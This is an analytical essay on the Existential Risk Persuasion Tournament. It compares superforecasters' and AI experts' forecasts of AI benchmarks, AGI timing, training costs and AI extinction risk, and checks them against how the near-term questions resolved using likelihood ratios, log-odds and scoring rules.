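The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the median AI expert gave 9%. The medians were 20.5% and 46% for 2050, and 74.8% and 87% for 2100. If the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2100, it passes 50% in about 2077 for superforecasters and 2055 for AI experts. The groups are then about 22 years apart, compared with 14 on the arrival of advanced AI. Both groups seem to have thought it would be harder for an AI to get Bostrom's approval than to pass the four tests that defined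 advanced AI.

During the tournament, the AI experts' forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive moved further apart, while the superforecasters' moved closer together. On the Bostrom question, the spread of the AI experts' median estimates roughly tripled, while the superforecasters' shrank by 42%. The superforecasters may have been learning from each other or conforming, and the change in spread alone isn't enough to tell which.

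### Explosive growth

Participants also estimated the chance that world output in some year before 2100 would be more than 15% above its previous peak. The median estimate was 2.75% among superforecasters, 19% among all experts, and 25% among the five AI experts who answered. These gaps are among the largest on any AI question not about extinction or catastrophe, though the AI experts' median fell to 5% in the larger postmortem survey.

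The superforecasters thought it about 75% likely that Bostrom would affirm general AI by 2100, but they thought explosive growth by that date very unlikely. Dividing their probability of explosive growth by their probability of general AI gives 4%. The same calculation gives 22% for all experts and 29% for AI experts. These figures are crude because the same people didn't necessarily answer both questions, and an economy could in principle grow that fast without general AI. But they suggest that the groups disagreed more about how much general AI would change the world than about whether it would be built this century.

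### Comparing dollars, years and probabilities

A ratio is a sensible way to compare two costs, since zero dollars means no spending and costs tend to grow in proportion to their size. It makes no sense for calendar years, because 2060 divided by 2046 is only 1.007 even though the dates are 14 years apart. A ratio of waiting times depends on the starting year. Counting from 2022, the waits are 38 and 24 years, a ratio of 1.6. Counting from 1956, when researchers held the first workshop on artificial intelligence, they are 104 and 90 years, a ratio of less than 1.2.

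Ratios of probabilities can also mislead, because a probability can't exceed 100% and the ratio between two high probabilities is therefore always small. The groups' probabilities that general AI will arrive by 2100 are 74.8% and 87%, a ratio of only 1.2. The same forecasts put the probability that it won't arrive by then at 25.2% and 13%, a ratio of nearly 2.

Log-odds avoid that inconsistency. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

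log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In log-odds, the experts' 3% forecast for AI extinction by 2100 is −3.48 and the superforecasters' 0.38% is −5.57, a difference of about 2.1. The difference would be the same size if participants had forecast survival instead. It also measures how much evidence it would take to move one group to the other's forecast. Moving from 0.38% to 3% would take evidence about eight times as likely to appear if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. For small probabilities, the difference in log-odds is close to the logarithm of the gap ratio, so the two measures rank disagreements about rare events in nearly the same order.

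The table compares the capability forecasts with those for catastrophe and extinction. Log-odds don't apply to the first two rows. The gap ratio for advanced AI is below 1 because the experts expected it to arrive sooner.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | Which experts | Gap ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of largest training run, 2024 | $35m | $60m | All | 1.7 | – |
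| Years from 2022 to advanced AI | 38 | 24 | AI | 0.6 | – |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% | AI | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% | AI | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% | AI | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | AI | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% | AI (five people) | 9 | 2.3 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | All | 3 | 1.1 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | AI (five people) | 2.2 | 1.2 |
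| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | AI (five people) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 | 2.75% | 25% | AI (five people) | 9 | 2.5 |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 | 2.75% | 19% | All | 7 | 2.1 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | AI | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | AI | 8 | 2.1 |

The table shows near agreement about measurable things in the near future and a nearly tenfold difference about transformative change, but part of this contrast comes from comparing different kinds of forecast. The ratio of 1.7 on spending compares the groups' central guesses, whereas the ratio of 8 on extinction compares the probabilities they gave to an event that both thought unlikely. A fairer comparison would use the probabilities they gave to unusually high spending.

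The superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was $70 million, so they gave about a 5% chance to spending above that. The experts' median was $60 million. If their uncertainty was proportionally as wide as the superforecasters' and followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they gave spending above $70 million about a 36% chance, which is about seven times as high. If their range was only half as wide, the probability is 23%, still close to five times as high. On these assumptions, the experts thought surprisingly high spending was much more likely than the superforecasters did, even though the groups' dollar forecasts differed only modestly.

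The same effect complicates the comparison between benchmarks and extinction. If two bell curves of equal width have centres 0.8 standard deviations apart, the probabilities of exceeding one threshold can be 7.2% and 25%, the groups' figures for MMLU. At a more distant threshold, they are 0.38% and 3%, the groups' figures for extinction. The ratio more than doubles although the curves are the same. A higher ratio on a rarer event is therefore weak evidence of a deeper disagreement. This doesn't prove that the groups disagreed equally about MMLU and extinction, because extinction isn't a score on a scale.

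The gap on AGI by 2030 also depends on which experts are counted. It is ninefold with the five AI experts but threefold with all experts, which is about the same as the gaps on the benchmarks. The tournament gap on economic growth is large with either group of experts. The 2022 forecasts are therefore weak evidence that the groups were an order of magnitude apart on when general AI would arrive. They are stronger evidence of a large disagreement about its effects, although the growth gap was only about threefold when more experts answered in the later survey.

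## How the near-term AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects including bioweapons, renewable energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute published its scores for the forecasts that September. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, but the AI experts had given the eventual results a higher probability than the superforecasters had on all three benchmarks and on the Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

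| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

If the benchmark percentages are the chances forecasters gave to the actual score or a better one, a forecaster whose median was exactly right would have given 50%. The AI experts' 21.4% then puts the MATH result at about the 79th percentile of their forecast. The MMLU and QuALITY results were at about their 75th and 57th percentiles, and misses of that size are unremarkable.

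The superforecasters' misses were larger. The same three results fell at about the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of their forecasts, so MATH and MMLU were near the top of their 90% range but still inside it. The Olympiad result fell outside their 90% range. They gave a 2.3% chance of gold by July 2025, so the medal came earlier than their 5th percentile.

### How much the experts' advantage is worth

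Anyone unsure which group understood AI progress better can use these results to update. The rule is to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable one group thought the result divided by how probable the other did:

new odds = old odds × (experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' probability)

The ratio for MATH is 2.3, so someone who began at even odds would move to 2.3 to 1, or about 70%, in favour of the AI experts.

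If the four results were independent, it would be correct to multiply the four ratios, which gives about 65. A 50% probability would then become 98.5%. The AI experts' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 for the full set of results, and the superforecasters' forecasts about 1 in 32,000.

But the four results aren't independent, because they all reflect language models improving faster than either group expected. A forecaster who didn't anticipate this would be too low on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, so multiplying the ratios would count the same mistake several times.

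In the extreme case, progress fast enough to win Olympiad gold by July 2025 would also guarantee the three benchmark results. The probability of all four would then equal the probability of the gold medal, which was 8.6% for AI experts and 2.3% for superforecasters. The ratio would be 3.7 instead of 65, and a starting probability of 50% would rise to 79%.

The Olympiad result is partly separate evidence from the other results. According to Epoch AI, researchers developed techniques around September 2024 that let them make good use of far more post-training, the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. This led to "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. These techniques probably helped more with Olympiad problems than with multiple-choice questions, and a forecaster could have expected steady gains from larger models without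 foreseeing the techniques.

The figure of 65 is also unreliable because it uses the groups' chances of a benchmark score being reached or exceeded, whereas the correct ratio compares how much probability each group placed close to the actual score. If the groups' forecasts were bell curves of equal width, the ratios would fall from 2.3 to 1.8 for MATH, from 3.5 to 2.3 for MMLU and from 2.2 to 1.4 for QuALITY. Even if all four results were independent, multiplying these three lower ratios by the Olympiad's 3.7 would give only about 21.

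With both corrections, the ratio is probably below 10. Even at a ratio of 4, an observer who had thought the superforecasters four times as likely to be the better guides to AI progress should now think the odds are even.

### What the largest training runs cost

The tournament also asked about two figures for the end of 2024, the cost of the largest training run and the price of computation. The institute's averages of 24.6% and 9.7% don't include these questions, and its summary gives no result for either. Outside estimates are uncertain because AI companies rarely publish their costs, but the estimates of spending all support the same conclusion.

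One of the most expensive runs of 2024 produced OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it probably ran from May to September, and estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million.

In another analysis, Epoch AI gives a lower figure of about $200 million, nearly all of it for pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. Even this figure is 5.7 times the superforecasters' median of $35 million, 3.3 times the experts' median of $60 million, and nearly three times the superforecasters' 95th percentile of $70 million. The higher figure of $390 million is 11 times the superforecasters' median and 6.5 times the experts'.

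Cost estimates for other companies' models released by the end of 2024 support the same conclusion as those for OpenAI's. Nana Bianca's *Charted*, a compilation of inflation-adjusted estimates, lists $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in 2023, and $170 million for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. These figures could easily be off by half; the same list has $79 million for GPT-4, which Epoch had earlier put at about $50 million. But the superforecasters' range would look reasonable only if the estimates for several companies were all far too high.

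The forecasts would look worse under a broader reading of "largest AI experiment". Epoch AI counts only the final run that produced the released model, not the trial runs that developers use to prepare for it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computation for research and training in 2024, so GPT-4.5's final run was less than a tenth of that spending.

The forecasts seem to have been low mostly because participants started from a figure that was five times too low. Those with low forecasts had said that the largest training runs cost about $10 million and had done so for years. GPT-4 cost about $50 million in August 2022, but OpenAI was keeping that figure secret. Two years later, the largest run cost between $200 million and $390 million, a fourfold to eightfold increase. If participants did start from $10 million, the superforecasters' $35 million implied a 3.5-fold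 increase and the experts' $60 million a sixfold one, so the experts were about right on growth and the superforecasters were not far below.

This makes the 2024 spending result weaker evidence about judgement than it first appears. It still counts against the superforecasters' 95th percentile, because people who know that companies keep their largest projects secret should allow for one several times larger than any they have heard of.

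Training cost is also an imperfect measure of AI progress. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training computation, and that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5. A forecaster who expected budgets to level off could therefore have been wrong about spending but right about capabilities, or the reverse.

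### The price of computation

The superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, with a 95th percentile of 1.5 × 10¹⁸.

Rental prices allow a rough check. At the low precision developers use for training, an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At $2 an hour, which Epoch AI gives as the general industry price, a dollar buys 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is 2.6 times the superforecasters' median and a little above their 95th percentile. Training runs get fewer operations per dollar than this because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

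Buying a chip and using it for years is cheaper than renting one. Not long after the tournament, Epoch estimated that the best-value graphics processors provided 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. At the growth rate of about 26% a year that Epoch had measured, this would have reached 6 × 10¹⁸ by the end of 2024, more than eight times the superforecasters' median. The superforecasters seem to have forecast a price for late 2024 that buyers could already beat in 2022 or 2023, which fits with Hadshar's remark that some participants had used old price data.

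This comparison is less certain than the one for spending. The number of operations per dollar depends on how long the buyer keeps the chip and how precise the arithmetic has to be, and an H100 performs far fewer operations per second at higher precision. Different assumptions about lifetime and precision could make the error much smaller. The experts generally forecast cheaper computation than the superforecasters did, so they were probably closer here too.

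### How to score percentiles

The overall result covers all 38 questions, many of which asked for percentiles. The Brier score doesn't work for those. A common alternative gives each percentile its own penalty. If q is the percentile written as a fraction, so that 0.95 stands for the 95th, then

penalty = q × (outcome − forecast) when the outcome is higher than the forecast,

penalty = (1 − q) × (forecast − outcome) when it is lower.

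For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. For a median, q is 0.5, so the penalties are 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.5 × 4 = 2. If two forecasters had given $7 and $9 as their 95th percentiles, their penalties would be 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.48 and 0.05 × 1.5 ≈ 0.08. The $7 forecast was closer to the outcome but gets the larger penalty, because a 95th percentile is supposed to be above the outcome nineteen times out of twenty.

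Like the Brier score, this rule rewards honesty. Raising a 95th percentile by a dollar adds 5 cents to the penalty if the outcome is lower and subtracts 95 cents if it is higher. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty until the chance of a higher outcome falls to one in twenty.

A penalty in dollars per kilogram can't sensibly be added to a Brier score for a forecast about the use of a nuclear weapon, so researchers usually standardise the scores. For each question, they record how many standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the scores are) each forecaster was above or below the average. A forecaster with a penalty of 1.5, on a question where the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, is one standard deviation better than average. The Forecasting Research Institute reports its results in these units.

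### Near parity overall

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a random member of the most accurate group would beat a random member of the least accurate group about 55% of the time.

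This does not mean the groups were equally good on AI. The experts did better on all three benchmarks and the Olympiad, but those four questions are only a small part of the 38. Standardised scores are also relative, so someone scores above average even on a question where everyone is badly wrong.

Standardising can also magnify differences that hardly matter. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. If one forecaster gives such an event a 1% chance and another gives it 3%, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0009, both excellent. But if most participants fall within that range, the gap can be a standard deviation or more and count as much as a serious disagreement about MMLU. A group could therefore make up for poor AI forecasts by giving these unlikely events 1% where others gave them 3%.

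A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the tournament's 3rd percentile. The questions about rare events may explain much of the gap. People who don't forecast regularly often give unlikely events probabilities like 15%. If the event doesn't happen, a 15% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0225, which is 225 times the penalty for a 1% forecast.

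### Simple rules and the power of the median

Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute says this is because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't occur, or quantities that change slowly.

A rule that in effect predicts no disaster will score better, in any period without one, than a careful forecaster who gives nuclear use a 2% chance. Three years without a disaster therefore can't show that the rule is better at forecasting catastrophes.

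For AI, extrapolating the recent trend would have worked well, unlike predicting no change. The best score on the MATH benchmark rose from about 7% in January 2021 to 50% in June 2022. Measured in log-odds, which keeps projected scores below 100%, another rise of the same size would have brought the score to 93% by late 2023. That forecast might have been too high for that date, but it would not have underestimated progress as the participants did.

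The trend in spending was just as informative. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the mistaken figure of $10 million in August 2022 would have grown to about $80 million by the end of 2024, more than either group's median. GPT-4's actual cost would have grown to about $270 million by the middle of 2024, between the two estimates for GPT-4.5. Epoch published this growth rate after the tournament, but it was already known in 2022 that costs were rising steeply.

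The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. This improvement was more than five times the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups. There was weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than assuming no change, but they were not more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

Taking the median cancels errors in opposite directions. If one forecaster is far too high on solar power and another is far too low, the median may be about right. But when most forecasters are too low, as they were on AI, the median is too low as well. The median forecasts for the largest AI training run were wrong by at least a factor of three.

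### Do experts foresee progress, or just expect it?

Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than both groups expected, and this time the experts were further off. The table compares the median forecasts for 2024 with what happened. Direct air capture uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. The spending row uses forecasts from all experts because so few AI experts answered.

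| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen from renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Direct air capture, million tonnes of CO₂ a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Largest training run | $35m | $60m | about $200m–390m |

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in every row, so they were more accurate only where change came quickly. On carbon capture, where change was slow, the experts forecast 60 times the actual amount and the superforecasters forecast 32 times.

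The AI experts may not have had any special knowledge of AI. People who choose to work on a technology probably expect it to succeed, and they hear more about their colleagues' plans than about the obstacles. If experts always forecast faster progress than superforecasters, they will look well informed in any field that happens to speed up, as AI did after 2022 and hydrogen did not.

The spending question fits this explanation only partly. Most of the experts who answered it did not specialise in AI, yet they forecast more spending than the superforecasters did, so enthusiasm for their own field can't explain the difference. The tournament's experts may have tended to expect rapid technological change in general, which would make their forecasts more accurate on AI questions and less accurate on climate ones.

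There is also a good argument that the AI experts had real expertise. Superforecasters had badly underestimated results on MATH and MMLU in an earlier contest, and participants could have found that out. The AI experts gave the later MATH and MMLU results 2.3 and 3.5 times the probability that superforecasters did, as they would if they had learned from how quickly language models were improving. An insider's knowledge of plans may also be a better guide in AI than in hydrogen, because developers could improve a language model with more chips and data, which they were already buying, whereas cheap hydrogen depends on new plants and cheap electricity.

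Two climate technologies and a few closely related AI results can't show whether the AI experts were more accurate on AI because of knowledge or optimism. A better test would be an AI technology that progressed less than both groups forecast. If the AI experts had forecast less progress on it than the superforecasters, that would be good evidence of knowledge, while a higher forecast would suggest optimism. For now, the safest conclusion is that the AI experts' forecasts were closer on AI, and that a habit of expecting fast progress may explain a good part of this.

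### The questions for 2030

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, but the cost of the largest training run has already exceeded both groups' median forecasts for that year, which were between about $100 million and $180 million. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent about $490 million training Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, and gets the same figure whether it prices the chips at rental rates or adds up the cost of hardware and electricity. This estimate is nearly twice the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2030, which was $250 million.

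The question is about the largest experiment by the end of 2030, so a later fall in spending can't make the forecasts correct. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Epoch AI projects that the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend since 2016 continues. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2050 was about $1 billion.

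Other questions are even more informative because the groups disagreed about them. The median AI expert gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. If Bostrom affirms this by then, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favour of the AI experts over the superforecasters, higher than for any of the four AI results so far. The ratio for all experts, whose median was 3%, will be 3.

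If Nick Bostrom does not say by 2030 that AGI exists, the result will barely favour the superforecasters over the AI experts, because both groups thought AGI by then was unlikely. The superforecasters gave a 99% chance that he would not say so and the AI experts gave 91%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.09.

For the date of the first publicly known "advanced AI", the AI experts' 90% range began in 2029 and the superforecasters' in 2035. An arrival before the end of 2030 would fall outside the superforecasters' range and possibly just inside the AI experts'. A later arrival would be consistent with both groups' medians, which were 2046 for the AI experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. The requirement that one system pass all four tests could also delay the date for reasons that have little to do with general ability, because companies that sell language models have little reason to train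 one on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Several economic questions bear more directly on the groups' main disagreement, which was how much advanced AI would change the world. They cover American spending on computer research and development, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. AI could do very well on tests for years without changing any of these much. Little movement in these figures while AI improves quickly would support superforecasters who expected powerful AI without explosive growth.

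The climate questions for 2030 will help test the experts' judgement, since they again cover green hydrogen and carbon capture. If the experts expect too much a second time, that would strengthen the suspicion that they are habitually optimistic about technology. Both groups expected about two declared international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, so that question will not show which group was more accurate.

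The 2030 forecasts of AI extinction and AI catastrophe will also do little to show whether the superforecasters or the AI experts forecast better, unless one of those events happens. The two groups' extinction forecasts differ by a factor of 200, but both put the chance of avoiding extinction by 2030 above 99.9%. If humanity survives, the likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters will be 1.0002. The AI experts' median forecast for catastrophe was 0.35%, so if none occurs, the ratio will be 1.003.

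## Whether more accurate forecasters saw more or less risk

Forecasters within each group disagreed a lot, which the group medians don't show. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that a quarter of the AI experts put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, below the median superforecaster's 0.38%, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. The experts' upper quartile is 48 times their lower quartile, while their median is eight times the superforecasters'. One way to choose between such different estimates is to see whether the forecasters with the best short-run records gave higher or lower ones.

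In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-run questions with their estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute also divided participants into four equal groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median risk estimates. More accurate participants did not consistently see more or less long-run risk. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy so far gives limited evidence about whose long-run estimates to trust.

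### How strong a link the data could have missed

A correlation in a sample of n people reaches statistical significance, at the usual 5% level, only if it is larger than about

1.96 ÷ √n.

A correlation must be at least 0.15 to be statistically significant among all 169 participants, and at least 0.37 among the 29 AI experts who forecast AI extinction. Only about 111 people finished the tournament, and if the analysis used them alone, the threshold would be 0.19. A true correlation exactly at the threshold would reach significance only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true correlation would have to be about 0.21 among all participants and 0.5 among the AI experts.

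Even a correlation of 0.15 could go with a large difference in risk estimates, because the estimates vary so much. Suppose they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and vary as widely as the AI experts' did. With a correlation of 0.15, the most accurate quarter's typical estimate would be three times the least accurate quarter's, or a third of it, depending on whether the correlation was positive or negative. With a correlation of 0.37 among the AI experts, the difference would be about fifteenfold.

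The null result is therefore good evidence against a tenfold difference between the most and least accurate participants, but not against a threefold one. Comparing quartiles doesn't help much, because each contains about 42 people. On the same assumptions, the 95% interval around a median of 1% would be roughly 0.3% to 3%.

Luck in the accuracy scores would also weaken any correlation between accuracy and risk estimates. Participants focused on a limited set of questions, and many of these have not resolved, so some people's scores probably depend on few outcomes. If half of the variation in scores is luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates will be measured as about 0.21.

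A more basic difficulty is that the participants most and least worried about AI made similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators. The working paper found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between them, according to a passage that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. People who give the same forecasts get the same scores, whatever they believe about 2100. One would therefore expect a correlation of roughly zero from such questions, even if one side is badly wrong about extinction.

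### Accuracy about AI in particular

The accuracy scores combine AI with the tournament's other subjects, and the institute's summary gives no separate correlation for the AI questions, which would be the most relevant figure here. Someone who expects technology in general to advance quickly would have done well on MATH and the Mathematical Olympiad but badly on hydrogen and carbon capture. If the same outlook leads to higher estimates of AI risk, people who were right about AI would have seen more risk, while people who were right about climate technology would have seen less. These two patterns could cancel out, leaving a combined correlation of zero.

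Questions about disasters could produce a link between accuracy and low risk estimates without anyone having understood AI better. Someone who gives every disaster a low probability, including AI extinction, would have scored slightly better on questions about disasters that didn't happen by 2025.

As a group, the AI experts were more accurate about AI than the superforecasters and also saw more risk. But this compares only two groups, which also differed in how they were recruited and how many dropped out. A better test would look within each group, for example at whether the superforecasters who gave the highest chance of AI winning Olympiad gold also gave the highest extinction estimates.

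Later evidence also mostly compares groups. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and AI company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement picked out the forecasting group Samotsvety, the site Metaculus and, less confidently, the forecaster Peter Wildeford as having done well in contests run by the blogger Scott Alexander. All three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny, that these forecasters belong to overlapping communities, and that confirmation bias may have helped the reader notice the pattern.

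A comment under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compares the forecasting group Samotsvety with the tournament's superforecasters. The commenter guesses that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the question and knew more about the technology. But the tournament had a larger sample and rewarded good forecasting, and the participants with the best reciprocal scores gave the lowest estimates of AI risk.

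### The best predictors of other people's forecasts

Within both groups, people who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts, as measured by reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source of risk. Hadshar gives the median AI forecasts for the top fifth of each group. The number of forecasters is in brackets.

| Forecast for 2100 | Top fifth of superforecasters (16) | All superforecasters (88) | Top fifth of AI experts (5) | All AI experts (29–30) |
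|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 0.088% | 0.38% | 0.24% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe | 1.82% | 2.13% | 3% | 12% |

Among these top scorers, the gap ratio falls from 8 to 2.7 on extinction and from 5.6 to 1.6 on catastrophe. The top experts' median for extinction is below the median for all superforecasters. But that median comes from only five people, and replacing one or two of them could easily have made it several times higher.

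Hadshar considers it plausible that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy in general, in which case the low estimates deserve more weight. The main objection is that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may have known how their colleagues think.

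That objection explains why the groups differ, but not why good scorers within each group gave lower estimates. This might be because people tend to assume that others agree with them. Suppose three people each predict that both groups' medians for AI extinction will equal their own estimate, and the organisers add up each person's errors in percentage points. The true medians are 0.38% and 3%.

| Own estimate | Error on superforecasters | Error on experts | Total |
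|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.37 | 2.99 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 0.62 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 9.62 | 7 | 16.6 |

All three make the same mistake, but it hurts the most pessimistic person far more. There is some evidence that this happened, since Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how much risk others saw. But the finding is also consistent with a less favorable explanation, that these participants misjudged the arguments as well as the people making them.

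The 2025 result makes it harder to treat good reciprocal scores as a sign that someone is right about extinction. If good reciprocal scorers gave low estimates only because they were more accurate forecasters, then

correlation(reciprocal score, risk) = correlation(reciprocal score, accuracy) × correlation(accuracy, risk).

Hadshar mentions evidence of a link between reciprocal scores and short-range accuracy, which is the first term on the right. The second term was close to zero, and no correlation is larger than 1, so the product should be close to zero however strong that link is. But good reciprocal scorers did give lower estimates, so something other than measured short-run accuracy probably explains most of the pattern. It might be social knowledge, or a kind of long-range judgement that questions about 2024 don't measure. Noise in the accuracy scores could also be obscuring part of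 the link.

### Criticism from independent reviewers

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two reviews of the working paper, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). It later had the AI model Claude compare the reviewers' suggestions with the journal version of the paper. The result, *Deep Analysis*, is unverified, so its account of the reviews should be read with some caution. It lists complaints that the paper's confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, that the paper did no statistical inference and did not estimate dependence, and that it combined forecasts inappropriately. The reviewers also asked whether dropouts had biased the results and whether seeing earlier published estimates had anchored participants' answers.

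A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement was surprised that the intervals for total extinction risk by 2100 had upper limits only two to five times their lower limits. Those intervals show how much a group's median might change with a different sample of similar people. They don't show how unsure each forecaster was, or how far the group might be from the truth. If everyone in a group said 1%, the interval would have no width, even if everyone was wrong.

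Teammates read the same arguments for months, so their forecasts are not independent, which also makes a link between accuracy and risk estimates harder to detect. If people worked in teams of 12, and both accuracy and risk estimates had a correlation of 0.3 between teammates, the 169 participants would provide about as much information as 85 independent people. The threshold for detecting a correlation would then rise from 0.15 to about 0.21.

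According to *Deep Analysis*, the journal version kept the working paper's statistical methods and discussed dropouts less. It did add a replication package, which should make it easier for outside researchers to analyse the forecasts.

### Whether short-range skill carries over

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no track record could show who is right about AI extinction, partly because the event is too unlike anything forecasters have practised on. An excellent record of forecasting elections, for example, would be no reason to believe someone who claimed without evidence that aliens would land within a year.

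Their other main reason is mathematical. Suppose forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. F is better, but if true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred, and the penalty on those questions is tiny. For an event with a true probability of 0.5%, G's Brier score is worse by an average of (0.01 − 0.005)² = 0.000025. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts for us to be 95% sure that F would score better. With a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, each would have to make about 100 million.

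These large numbers apply only if F and G forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels when their scores are compared, and a rough calculation gives about 100,000 questions under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would have true probabilities below 1%, so a contest made up entirely of such questions could need only about 1,000.

Researchers would need even fewer questions to distinguish forecasts as far apart as the two groups' medians. If 100 independent events each had a 3% chance, the chance that none of them happened would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Researchers could use such events to discover that the things someone gives a 3% chance usually happen much less often than that. Finding suitable events is the harder problem, since nobody has 100 that resemble AI extinction.

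Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that risk estimates are too high. They think unsure forecasters have reason to report the upper end of their range, because a logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero to an event that then happens. This seems overstated, since a forecaster who considers 0.01% and 1% equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is also the right probability to use in a decision. The tournament didn't score its forecasts for 2100 against outcomes anyway.

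Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at forecasting AI milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, carries over to later milestones. They would also trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose, because earlier research found that experts forecast worse. The tournament's scores give little support to that preference, since superforecasters and experts scored about equally overall and the AI experts scored better on AI questions.

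Evidence from ordinary forecasting is only partly encouraging. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports that, across about a million resolved questions, crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds. AI forecasters could at least answer thousands of questions about rare events cheaply, which would make a contest like the one between F and G more practical.

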